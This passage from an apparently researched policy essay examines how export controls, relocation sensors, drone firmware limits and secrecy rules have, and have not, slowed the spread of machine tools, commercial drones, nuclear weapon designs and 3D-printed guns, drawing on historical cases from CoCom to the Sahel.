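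Without CoCom, the Soviet Union would probably still have been behind, though by less than seven years. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, judge that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but they also describe a Soviet system that wasted much of what it smuggled in. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be trying to get the same IBM computer, sometimes through rival intelligence services. Soviet engineers also had little contact with American engineers, from whom they might have picked up tacit knowledge. Marks gives export controls a critical role in the West's victory but points out that Stalin and his successors chose to trade little with the West, which made the controls far easier to enforce.

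CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is voluntary, and no member can veto another's exports. Russia was a founding member.

### Russian imports since 2022

Russia's machine-tool industry almost collapsed in the 1990s. By the mid-2010s the country imported as much as 90% of its machine tools, including many for arms plants. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other governments tightened their export rules. Taiwan tightened its controls in January 2023, and some European machinery could still be legally sold to Russia until the EU banned it in December 2023.

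Estimates of what still reached Russia vary enormously. IStories searched customs records for about 35 brands, almost all from outside Russia and China, and found at least 6.4 billion roubles' worth (roughly $70 million) of machines and components in 2023. The founder of Rhodus, a research group that studies Russian missile production, told IStories that the true figure was probably much larger, because goods arriving through Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan leave few records and importers mislabel parts. The Economic Security Council of Ukraine (ESCU), a think tank, counted all suppliers. Litnarovych's *Russia Acquires a Whopping $18.2 Billion in CNC Machines Despite Sanctions* reports the ESCU's finding that Russia acquired over 22,000 CNC machines between the start of 2023 and July 2024. The $18.2 billion also includes components and consumables. Russia was therefore acquiring nearly 1,160 machines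 a month, compared with the 1,022 CNC turning and machining centres its own factories made in all of 2021.

Most of Russia's foreign machine tools now come from China. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025) puts China's share at 20% before the invasion, 62% at the end of 2022 and 71% in 2024. ESCU puts it at 80–90% for 2023 and 2024, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*. On either estimate, Russia replaced most of its Western suppliers within about a year. In *China's Support for Russia*, Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026) name China as a key reason the Russian arms industry has held up better than most analysts expected.

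Chinese machines are only a partial substitute. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve* followed four years of Moscow's main machine-tool exhibition and found Chinese machines with Japanese and German control systems. In 2026 one sanctioned Chinese company was showing a machine with a control panel from the Japanese firm Fanuc. Charter97 (2025) quotes a Russian machinery executive who said that China had begun to require a special licence for machines accurate to 3 or 4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). If this single account is correct, Russia's main supplier now also restricts the most precise machines.

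Western machines still reach Russia through other countries, mainly Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China, including Hong Kong. The German toolmaker Gühring announced in May 2022 that it was leaving Russia. C4ADS found that between then and July 2023, Gühring's Moscow subsidiary received at least 979 shipments containing the company's products through a group of Turkish companies. A Spanish dealer told IStories that it had sold a used Swiss machine to a Turkish buyer, who arranged the transport and apparently sent it on to Russia under the dealer's name.

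Some sales involved the manufacturers more directly. German investigators raided the machine-tool maker Spinner on suspicion that it knowingly supplied about 20 machines to Russia's arms industry, and prosecutors have charged three people. Russia also gets machine tools from Serbia, which has not joined the EU's sanctions. The Insider's *Serbian manufacturer Grindex supplied Russia with €27.5 million in machine tools* (2026) gives that figure for three years of imports of the company's products.

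The controls did hinder Russian manufacturers. C4ADS found Russian importers turning to second-hand machines, which it takes as a sign that new ones had become hard to get. In 2023 a Russian maker of missile launchers sued Gühring's Moscow subsidiary for breaching two supply contracts. The subsidiary may have failed to fulfil them on time because its Turkish deliveries had been disrupted. These are signs of delay at particular plants, and nobody has used them to estimate how many fewer weapons Russia made.

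### Spare parts, software and service

Machine tools wear out. Their cutters need constant replacement, and their control systems need repair and sometimes a code from the manufacturer to start. A factory that has bought a machine therefore still depends on its maker or on someone who can obtain the maker's parts.

*Western machinery at the heart of Russian arms producers like Kalashnikov* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes how cheaply Russian arms plants have met this need. According to leaked documents, the Russian arm of Galika, a Swiss machinery dealer, had service and parts contracts with 87 companies between 2024 and late 2025, 51 of them in the defence sector. The contracts were worth nearly $3 million in total, and the largest client, the weapons maker Kalashnikov, accounted for almost $800,000. Allen Maggard, the C4ADS analyst who wrote *War Machine*, told Yurchenko that the EU should target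 the consumables that keep these machines running, since the machines are already in Russia.

Control systems may be a better target than finished machines because fewer companies make them. StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling* argues that Siemens and Fanuc, whose systems reach Russian arms plants inside Chinese machines, are the only remaining point of leverage. Pressure on the two companies would have limits, because control units are much smaller than milling machines and so easier to smuggle, and those already installed keep working after their maker leaves the market. The founder of Rhodus thought Russia could continue the war for "quite a long time" even if Western deliveries ended.

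### Machines that stop when moved

Manufacturers have tried to keep control of machines after the sale by building in a relocation sensor, which locks the machine if it detects movement, strong vibration or a change in satellite position. The owner then needs a code from the manufacturer to restart it, and the manufacturer can refuse if the machine has been moved somewhere it shouldn't be. American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs* reports that in 2001 one maker began fitting motion detectors to machines bound for other Asian countries. The Japanese firm Mazak announced in December 2007 that it was fitting them to all its new machines. DMG MORI, a large German-Japanese manufacturer, says it equips all its machines with satellite-based detectors. Proposals for location checks on AI chips use a similar idea.

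Locks that disable a machine when it is moved also burden lawful owners. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes an owner who found that his expensive milling machine would shut down if he moved it at all and stay locked until the maker sent a code.

No manufacturer has published how many diverted machines its sensors have disabled, so most evidence of how well they work comes from people who get round them. A Russian supplier told a reporter posing as a customer that it arranged fictitious sales to a company in a neighbouring country, which then obtained the machine and its activation codes from the manufacturer. The supplier said it would usually turn down an order if the machine had a tracker that would reveal the move to Russia, which suggests the sensors stop some sales. But another Russian firm offered to disable a tracker for the equivalent of $5,600 to $11,200,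 a small addition to the price of a machine that may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The sensors also don't help with machines that never leave the country. According to StateWatch, an internal investigation at DMG MORI found that former employees of its Russian companies had sold 122 units without management's approval. The Russian state later took control of DMG MORI's factory in Ulyanovsk. Relocation sensors work best against buyers who need the manufacturer's help and have no front company to request it.

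### Small buyers

Machine tools could be controlled largely because few firms could make the best ones, and buyers needed those firms again for parts, codes and repairs. The machines' size helped less than one might expect. Toshiba Machine was able to ship four 220-tonne machines under false papers because no official inspected them, although machines that large are easy to inspect.

Hardly any of this concerns small actors. The multilateral lists concentrate on machines of exceptionally high precision, which a militant group or criminal workshop rarely needs, while ordinary used CNC machines are easy to buy from dealers and at auctions. Even in Russia, one importer told IStories that it supplies small private businesses with machines that are five to ten years old, for products that don't need great accuracy. *Machine Tools as WMDs* listed terrorists among those whom relocation sensors would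 thwart, but the buyers in the cases above were states or companies, most of them linked to arms production. A small group that wanted a propeller mill would need several million dollars and skilled staff before it had to worry about a licence. The controls can still affect such a group indirectly, by limiting how many missiles a supplier state can make and give away.

Closed AI models keep their users dependent on the developer much as these machines do, while open-weight models do not.

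## Commercial drones

Small actors had little part in the trade in precision machine tools, but they buy drones in large numbers. For most of the twentieth century, a group that wanted to watch or bomb an enemy from the air needed an air force or a government that would supply one. By 2017 militants were doing both with camera drones bought online. Most of these were quadcopters, battery-powered aircraft with four rotors that hover on their own and send live video to the person flying them. Manufacturers had developed them for photographers, farmers and hobbyists. The software that keeps a quadcopter level replaces much of a pilot's training, just as the control unit of a CNC machine replaces much of a lathe operator's.

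### Thresholds made for missiles

The main international agreement on exports of uncrewed aircraft, the Missile Technology Control Regime, dates from April 1987, more than twenty years before the consumer quadcopter. Governments set it up to limit the spread of missiles and aircraft that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It is voluntary, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* lists 35 members, including most of the main missile manufacturers.

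The regime sorts aircraft by range and payload. Category I covers those that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple early nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, members should have "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these aircraft, and the guidelines cover both armed and unarmed drones. Category II includes drones with the same range but a smaller payload, and members decide on these exports case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that the regime does not control drones that fall below both categories.

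A quadcopter falls far below the regime's range and payload thresholds. The DJI Phantom 4, a popular model from 2016, weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler 2018) puts its maximum transmission range at just over three miles. The range threshold is about 60 times that distance, and the payload threshold is more than 350 times the weight of the whole aircraft. If the thresholds had been low enough to cover the Phantom, exporters would have needed licences for ordinary camera equipment.

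The regime did restrict sales of large armed drones to states. The United States turned down several Middle Eastern governments, and some of them instead bought drones from China, which is not a member.

### Islamic State around Mosul

In October 2016 a bomb hidden in an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. Three months later the group released a video of modified quadcopters dropping small munitions on vehicles and people. Rassler, a researcher at the US Military Academy, found that the campaign peaked in the spring of 2017, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, with 60 to more than 100 bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. The American special operations commander recalled a day when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Although their side controlled the airspace, the troops under the drones could respond only with small arms.

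The drones killed few people by the standards of that war. Military officials put the total at more than a dozen. Injuries are harder to estimate. Rassler writes of dozens, but a surgeon in Mosul said in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten people a day injured in drone attacks. At that rate, the total would soon reach hundreds. Residents described checking the sky every time they left the house.

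Islamic State bought drones and related equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. One of its networks belonged to two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Sujan and Ataul Sobuj, who used technology firms in Britain, Bangladesh and later Spain as fronts. Between October 2014 and August 2015 the network bought from nine American and Canadian companies. On one day in March 2015 Sujan placed twelve orders, worth more than $16,000 in total, with one company for the same batch of drone parts, to be delivered to a Turkish town an hour's drive from Islamic State territory. These purchases appear to have been legal. The FBI believed that the group wanted much of this early equipment to counter American drones. The network later turned to buying complete quadcopters.

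Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, investigated the origins of nine quadcopters recovered in the field. None of the retailers it identified had supplied the brothers' earlier orders. Someone bought one of the drones through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated it that November, apparently in Britain. Investigators found it in northern Iraq soon afterwards.

An American strike killed Sujan in December 2015, and within days police arrested associates in Britain and Bangladesh. Sobuj kept buying through a new company until Spanish police arrested him in September 2017. The bombing campaign peaked more than a year after the first arrests. It declined once Islamic State lost Mosul and American aircraft had destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools. By September 2017 reported sightings had fallen to seven a month.

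Islamic State was unusually large for a small actor. It governed cities, ran weapons factories and had its drone crews fill in standard forms before and after flights. But the modifications were simple enough for what Rassler's earlier research called a "sophisticated high schooler" to make.

### The spread since Mosul

Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026) counts 364 drone strikes worldwide in 2018 and over 42,000 in 2025. The figures come from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit that records political violence. ACLED reached global coverage only about six years ago, so some of the increase probably reflects better recording. Most of the increase is real, however, and comes mainly from the war between Russia and Ukraine, which accounts for about four in five strikes since 2018.

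ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) found that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025.

Islamic State's example was public from January 2017, and some groups copied it quickly. That October, Mexican police arrested four men who had a drone rigged with an explosive. Yet the first recorded drone strike by an armed group in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, came in September 2023, more than six years after the peak at Mosul. Export controls can't explain that gap, because quadcopters were on sale the whole time. *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups*, a January 2024 study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, described armed groups' use of drones in Africa as "still at an early stage" and mainly for surveillance.

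After that, drone attacks spread fast. In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) analysed 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate, was the first to attack and has attacked most often. The predecessor of the Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg separatist movement in northern Mali, started ten months later, but the movement then advanced faster than JNIM. The lag between one group adopting a capability and the next group adopting it has shrunk to as little as two months. Operators have also become more skilled. Lyammouri and Milnes rated about 71% of them as basic in 2024 and 43% in 2025.

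The war in Ukraine probably did much to spread the know-how that small actors had lacked. In 2025, Ukraine's defence procurement agency supplied 2.4 million first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by live video, and the country had more than 500 drone manufacturers. Both armies published a lot of footage. Rassler told ADF (2026), a US military magazine about African security, that extremists' drone work in Africa was "mostly homegrown" and that they could learn what they needed from YouTube and Instagram. Milnes told the magazine that AI tools now further reduce the need for technical expertise.

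In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack by an armed group in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry's figures, reported alongside ACLED's in The Guardian (2026), are 0, 61 and 333. Both counts rose each year, though the ministry's 2025 figure is more than twice ACLED's.

Mexican cartels use drones mostly for purposes other than attacks, so counts of attacks miss nearly all of their drone use. A report by NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, covers armed drone incidents from 2021 to 2025. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the centre's total as 221, or about 13% of drone attacks worldwide by organisations that the United States lists as terrorist. Of these, 42 are attributed to the Jalisco cartel, the most for any identified group, and 136 have no confirmed perpetrator (DroneXL, 2026). But according to the US intelligence director's office, ODNI,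 several cartels were flying hundreds of drones a day by early 2025, mostly to watch border authorities.

In Myanmar, resistance groups began assembling drones from commercial parts after the military seized power in 2021. According to Lyammouri and Milnes, the only other armed groups outside the Sahel to have launched coordinated drones in comparable numbers are Hezbollah and Hamas. Myanmar, Sudan and Syria together account for 30% of recorded deaths from drone strikes since 2018, although that figure includes strikes by governments.

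Yemen's Houthi movement is closer to a state. It rules much of the country's north, and with Iranian help it flies drones with a far longer range than any quadcopter. It also supplies other armed groups, which then don't need to buy drones commercially. ADF reports that al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, received significant shipments of weapons from the Houthis in early 2026, including drones.

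### Flight limits in the drone's own software

DJI, a Chinese company, makes most of the world's consumer drones, which gave it a means of control that no government had. Its drones compare their satellite position with a stored map of restricted zones. Until recently, they would not take off inside a no-fly zone or enter one. In April 2017 the technology press reported that DJI had drawn such zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria. A month later the company announced that owners would have to activate their drones through its website, so that it could apply each country's flight rules. If an owner did not comply, the drone would lose its live video and could not fly more than 50 metres from the pilot.

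The zones over Iraq and Syria were apparently aimed at militants, but there is little sign that they worked. In late June 2017, two months after the zones were first reported, a soldier fighting near Raqqa in Syria told French journalists that two or three drones attacked his unit's area every day, up to 16 times in all. Attacks later declined, but the decline coincided with Islamic State's loss of Mosul and the American air strikes, so it is not good evidence that the software worked. Islamic State reportedly found ways around the limits, though Rassler was not sure that these workarounds were effective. The group also built its own aircraft, which had no such limits. A zone that grounded every DJI drone could also have grounded those of the Iraqi forces, who had started copying the group's tactics.

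Like the safeguards built into AI models, a flight limit in a drone's firmware (its built-in software) mainly stops people who don't remove it. DJI (2025) describes its own limits, introduced in 2013, as a voluntary feature to prevent pilots from "unintentionally flying" into restricted airspace. In January 2025, following similar changes in Europe, it stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States and said that responsibility rested with the operator. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, the app still displays a warning near airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires but no longer stops the flight. The change hardly matters to a militant group, but it removes an obstacle for careless or impulsive people, who are far more numerous.

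DJI justified the change partly by pointing to Remote ID, a system in which a drone broadcasts its identity and location by radio. American rules require most registered drones to do this and to transmit the position of the pilot or the take-off point. This is meant to help police find people flying near airports or prisons. Remote ID does not prevent flights or delay purchases, but it raises the risk of arrest for people who fly an unmodified drone where police are monitoring the signals, and it makes a drone that is not broadcasting look suspicious near a stadium. It has no effect in northern Mali, where no authority can act on the signal.

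### China's export controls

Most consumer drones, and most of the motors, batteries and cameras in homemade ones, come from Chinese factories, so China's government is better placed than any other to slow the spread of small drones. Since September 2023 it has required export licences for some higher-performance civilian drones and for parts such as certain engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. It also forbids exporters to sell any civilian drone they know is intended for military use. It put temporary controls on some consumer models and lifted them a year later, when it tightened the rules on parts.

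Chinese officials said the rules were meant to protect national security and keep civilian drones out of wars. Russia and Ukraine were both buying large numbers of them at the time. The rules also gave China something to bargain with in a trade dispute, soon after it had restricted exports of two metals used in chipmaking. The clearest case of delay came from a separate measure, the sanctions China imposed in October 2024 on Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold to Taiwan. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone while it looked for another supplier.

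Nothing comparable seems to have happened to armed groups. JNIM carried out its first drone strike in the month the controls took effect. In February 2025 the Azawad Liberation Front attacked an airport with a modified Chinese surveillance drone that can carry up to ten kilograms, though the group may have bought it before the controls began. The ban on military sales depends on what the exporter knows, and a factory that ships quadcopters to a foreign wholesaler seldom learns who will fly them.

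### The American restrictions of December 2025

On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment in the United States, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List. New models on this list cannot get the approval needed for sale. Already approved models can still be sold, and owners can keep flying them. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the defence and homeland security departments can grant waivers, and that DJI and its Chinese rival Autel face additional restrictions.

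The commission's fact sheet, FCC (2025), mentions criminals and terrorists, but it also promises to "unleash American drone dominance", and much of the underlying security case concerns espionage. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* lists among the government's reasons drone incursions at critical infrastructure and unauthorised surveillance. Converge Digest adds the theft of sensitive data and the disruption of events such as the 2026 World Cup.

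The measure is poorly suited to keeping drones from small actors. An American-made quadcopter is no harder to misuse than a Chinese one, and a criminal in the United States can still buy last year's DJI model. Groups in Mexico or Mali buy their drones elsewhere. If the restrictions last, they will probably raise prices for American buyers, including the farmers and fire departments that have relied on cheap Chinese drones.

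### Substitutes and shortages

Small drones were easy to substitute because they contain almost nothing unique to drones. Their motors, batteries, cameras and navigation chips are also used in toys, phones and model aircraft, and much of the flight software is free. A buyer refused by one shop could try another or assemble a drone from parts, and Islamic State did both. In this respect, drones are much closer to encryption, with its hundreds of suppliers, than to machine tools.

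Some of the better-documented obstacles were routine commercial checks. One company cancelled Sujan's order for ten devices that detect hidden GPS trackers because the delivery address did not match the payment account. Turkish authorities held a shipment of ten test kits for rocket flight computers and returned it to the seller. Such checks cost little. Rassler argued for more effort to trace supply networks and stop dual-use goods on their way to war zones. NCITE's researchers have reached a similar view of the cartels, which treat drones as replaceable commodities. The researchers look for the points where the cartels depend on commercial markets, transport and technical expertise.

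Evidence from the Sahel gives this approach some support. Lyammouri and Milnes judge that the damage groups there can do is probably limited more by their stock of drones than by their skill. JNIM increasingly favours drones that drop explosives and return over ones that destroy themselves on impact, which lets it attack often without using up its supply. Tighter supply might therefore reduce the number and severity of attacks even if every group already owns drones. No study has shown that export controls caused any current shortage.

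### Counter-drone defence

Controls did little to keep drones away from armed groups, so governments have mostly relied on stopping the drones in the air. Defenders use radar and radio receivers to detect a drone, then jam its signal or bring it down with guns, nets, missiles or lasers.

Defending against drones can cost far more than attacking with them. Islamic State spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, and the Pentagon answered with a $700 million emergency programme. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the programme was also meant to deal with drones from Iran, China and others. But the imbalance also appears in individual engagements. American warships in the Red Sea have fired missiles costing about $2 million each at Houthi drones that probably cost a small fraction of that. A missile that saves a ship is worth its cost, but an attacker with a large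 stock of cheap drones can exhaust a defender's missiles.

Cheaper defences are improving. Ukraine now uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars or less. At a demonstration in Indiana in August 2025, a microwave weapon made by the American company Epirus disabled all 61 drones sent against it, 49 of them with a single pulse. Each shot costs little more than the electricity it uses, but the weapon itself is expensive and protects only the area around it.

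Coverage is the harder problem, because an attacker can choose a target that has no defences. Most targets in the Sahel have none. Defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents, and armed groups penetrated even the best-funded military sites without encountering any. When the Azawad Liberation Front sent about 25 drones against a camp at Gao airport in March 2026, a Russian air-defence system intercepted most of the first wave but failed against the second.

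Lyammouri and Milnes simulated the effects of better defensive equipment. A site with integrated detection, jamming and interceptors would cut its expected losses by between 48% and 89%, with pipelines at the bottom of that range because equipment at pumping stations can't protect the pipe between them. The same equipment would stop about 90% of standard drones but only 51% of those steered through an optical cable, which jamming does not affect. The Azawad Liberation Front has had cable-steered drones since July 2025. These simulated results are based partly on Ukrainian training data, and real crews may do worse. Supplying smoke grenades and training soldiers to use them was one of the cheapest measures simulated, and it reduced expected casualties by 17% to 25% even at sites with no other defence.

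## Weapon designs: nuclear weapons and 3D-printed guns

Customs officers can, at least in principle, stop a drone or a milling machine at a border, but a weapon design is information, like the encryption program PGP, and anyone can email it abroad. PGP worked as soon as somebody installed it, while the holder of a weapon design still has to build the weapon. That takes materials, equipment and skill, which are very hard to get for a nuclear bomb and have become easy to get for a 3D-printed gun.

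### Three physicists at Livermore

In the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of additional states would build nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to see whether outsiders could design one without secret information. It chose two physicists with new doctorates, added a third a year later, and asked them to produce a credible design using published sources and some computer support. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would reveal a secret through their reactions. They completed their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the experiment ended the following April.

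Popular accounts overstate how certain it is that the bomb would have worked. A State Department announcement from the time called the design workable. One of the physicists later recalled a senior Livermore scientist, James Frank, saying that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The historian Alex Wellerstein was unconvinced, pointing out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that Livermore's own reviewers had called confidence in the expected yield unwarranted and that censors had removed most of their reasoning. In papers released since then, Frank tells officials that the experiment was a success. This is some evidence that the design would have worked, but Frank edited the report on the experiment, and the technical evidence is still secret.

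Even with a sound design, making a bomb would have required plutonium. Livermore estimated that plants to produce it would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done the design work, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

### The hydrogen bomb article

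In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said that everything in it came from unclassified sources. But under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

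Judge Robert Warren blocked publication that March. In his ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the weapon sooner. He argued that timing can matter a great deal even if other countries would get the bomb eventually, and gave the example of Germany's failure to get its V-1 and V-2 weapons working early enough to affect the Second World War.

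The order held for about six months. During that time, other people set out to show that the supposed secret was already available. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. In September the Madison Press Connection published another letter, by Charles Hansen, a private citizen. The Justice Department dropped the case a day later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The magazine ran the article unaltered in November, six months late by Morland's count.

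Restraining one publisher achieved little, because several other people could supply the same information. But there is also little evidence that the government's defeat caused harm. Five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Since then, only India and North Korea have said they tested one, and many outside experts doubt India's claim. Nobody has shown that either country learned anything from Morland.

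### Tacit knowledge

The best-known explanation for why designs help so little comes from the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which, like the ability to ride a bicycle, people have to learn through practice or from somebody who already has it. If design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would to some extent be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

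Much of their evidence is about how badly people underestimated the task. Their newspaper summary of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes how the physicist Edward Teller was advised not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had not expected. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

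Livermore's own early failures, which *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes, are further evidence. The article, by Michael Aaron Dennis, appeared in the CIA's journal. The laboratory opened in 1952 with full access to what Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two test devices fizzled, and one did not even knock over the tower it stood on.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and it tested its bomb within months of having enough plutonium, so most of the four years probably went on making material. Livermore's designers were trying out new kinds of weapon, so they could not simply apply what Los Alamos knew. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all worked, which would be surprising if the missing skills were extremely hard to recreate.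 MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves say their research does not rule out someone building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts.

A government can also acquire tacit knowledge by hiring someone who has it, as Iran apparently did with a former Soviet weapons scientist. Manufacturers can build it into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once worked only in laboratories with an unusually gifted technician. Laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure, but does not stop it. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the stronger claim that weapons can be uninvented.

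### Libya and the Khan network

Libya tried to avoid these difficulties by buying nuclear technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work and sold through a network of middlemen and manufacturers. The network's centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, were meant to give Libya the material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, described this history in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

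Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. The Libyan official who met him declined because the country lacked the people and industry to use it. Libya bought some drawings and components in 1991, but a United Nations embargo the next year left much of the equipment it had ordered in storage in Dubai. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, but it did not run one successfully until October 2000. It then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model, but Khan's network never delivered the rotating parts.

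In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya documents on designing and manufacturing a nuclear weapon. The agency found no sign that anyone had worked on them, and judged that Libya could not design or make the components.

In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer explains the failure. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s, leaving few people able to plan or check a complicated project. The country trained too few scientists and had to hire foreigners. Its own scientists often did not come to work, and the regime could hardly dismiss them because it had nobody to replace them. Some expensive equipment broke and nobody could repair it. Staff left other equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it.

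The bomb documents are an imperfect test of how much a design helps, because Libya had them for only about two years before it gave up its programme in December 2003. It also had little reason to start work on a weapon without enriched uranium. The centrifuges are better evidence, because Libya wanted them badly but took more than three years to get one of the assembled machines working.

Nobody knows how far the network's designs travelled. Much of its sensitive information was in electronic form, and investigators found that several members had weapon documents, so governments can't rely on the files having stayed secret. Governments' main remaining protection is the difficulty of getting nuclear material and the industry to use it.

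### Aum Shinrikyo

No small actor has come close to building a nuclear weapon, so the best evidence of what such a group can do with money and scientists comes from chemical and biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had about 10,000 members in Japan and assets that most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and wanted weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. The sect recruited science graduates, bought property and equipment through its own companies, and worked on chemical and biological weapons from 1990 to 1995. Japanese police were wary of investigating a religious organisation and largely left it alone until the end of that period.

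The biological programme failed completely, as far as anyone can tell. The sect tried several times to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo, but no death has been traced to these attempts. Later analysis showed the anthrax it released came from a harmless strain. The man in charge had studied virology at a leading university, but this gave him little of the specific experience he needed.

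The sect's chemists did better, producing the nerve agent sarin. Attacks with it killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. This still fell far short of the plan. The sect had spent millions of dollars on a factory meant to produce sarin by the tonne, but the factory never worked properly, and the batch used on the subway was impure and made in a hurry.

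Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that much of the trouble was organisational. Asahara gave jobs to people he trusted, and secrecy limited whom members could ask for help. They had to learn by trial and error, which slowed them down and caused accidents. A different group might have managed better, and one case isn't enough to establish how often such attempts would fail. But Aum did not lack published information, and it had more money, more scientists and more freedom from the police than almost any small actor could expect.

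### The Liberator and its successors

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by the law student Cody Wilson, put the files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator on its website. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down, under the same export rules on "technical data" that it had once applied to encryption. The group complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites and stayed there.

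The lawsuits that followed had almost no effect on who could get the files. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing, as PGP's publishers had, that the First Amendment protected publication. An appeals court refused in 2016 to suspend the government's order while the case continued. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the group publish. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release on 31 July, but the group had already put files back online for a few days. Wilson then offered to mail them to American customers on a memory stick. In 2020 the government moved most of these controls to the Commerce Department, which still requires a licence to put certain ready-to-use gun files on the open internet. An appeals court allowed the transfer in 2021.

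For several years the files did little harm, because the Liberator was a poor gun. When police in New South Wales printed and fired two copies, one burst. Printers were also expensive and unreliable. Hobbyists then shared better designs, and the price of a usable printer fell to a few hundred dollars. In 2020 a German designer who called himself JStark released detailed instructions for the FGC-9, a more capable gun intended for people in countries with strict gun laws. Resistance fighters in Myanmar were making it within about two years, mostly as a stopgap until they could capture or buy factory weapons.

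Police in about 20 American cities recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to data collected by Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws. Some of the increase may be due to officers getting better at recognising them. Printed guns are still a tiny share of the several hundred thousand crime guns that American police trace each year.

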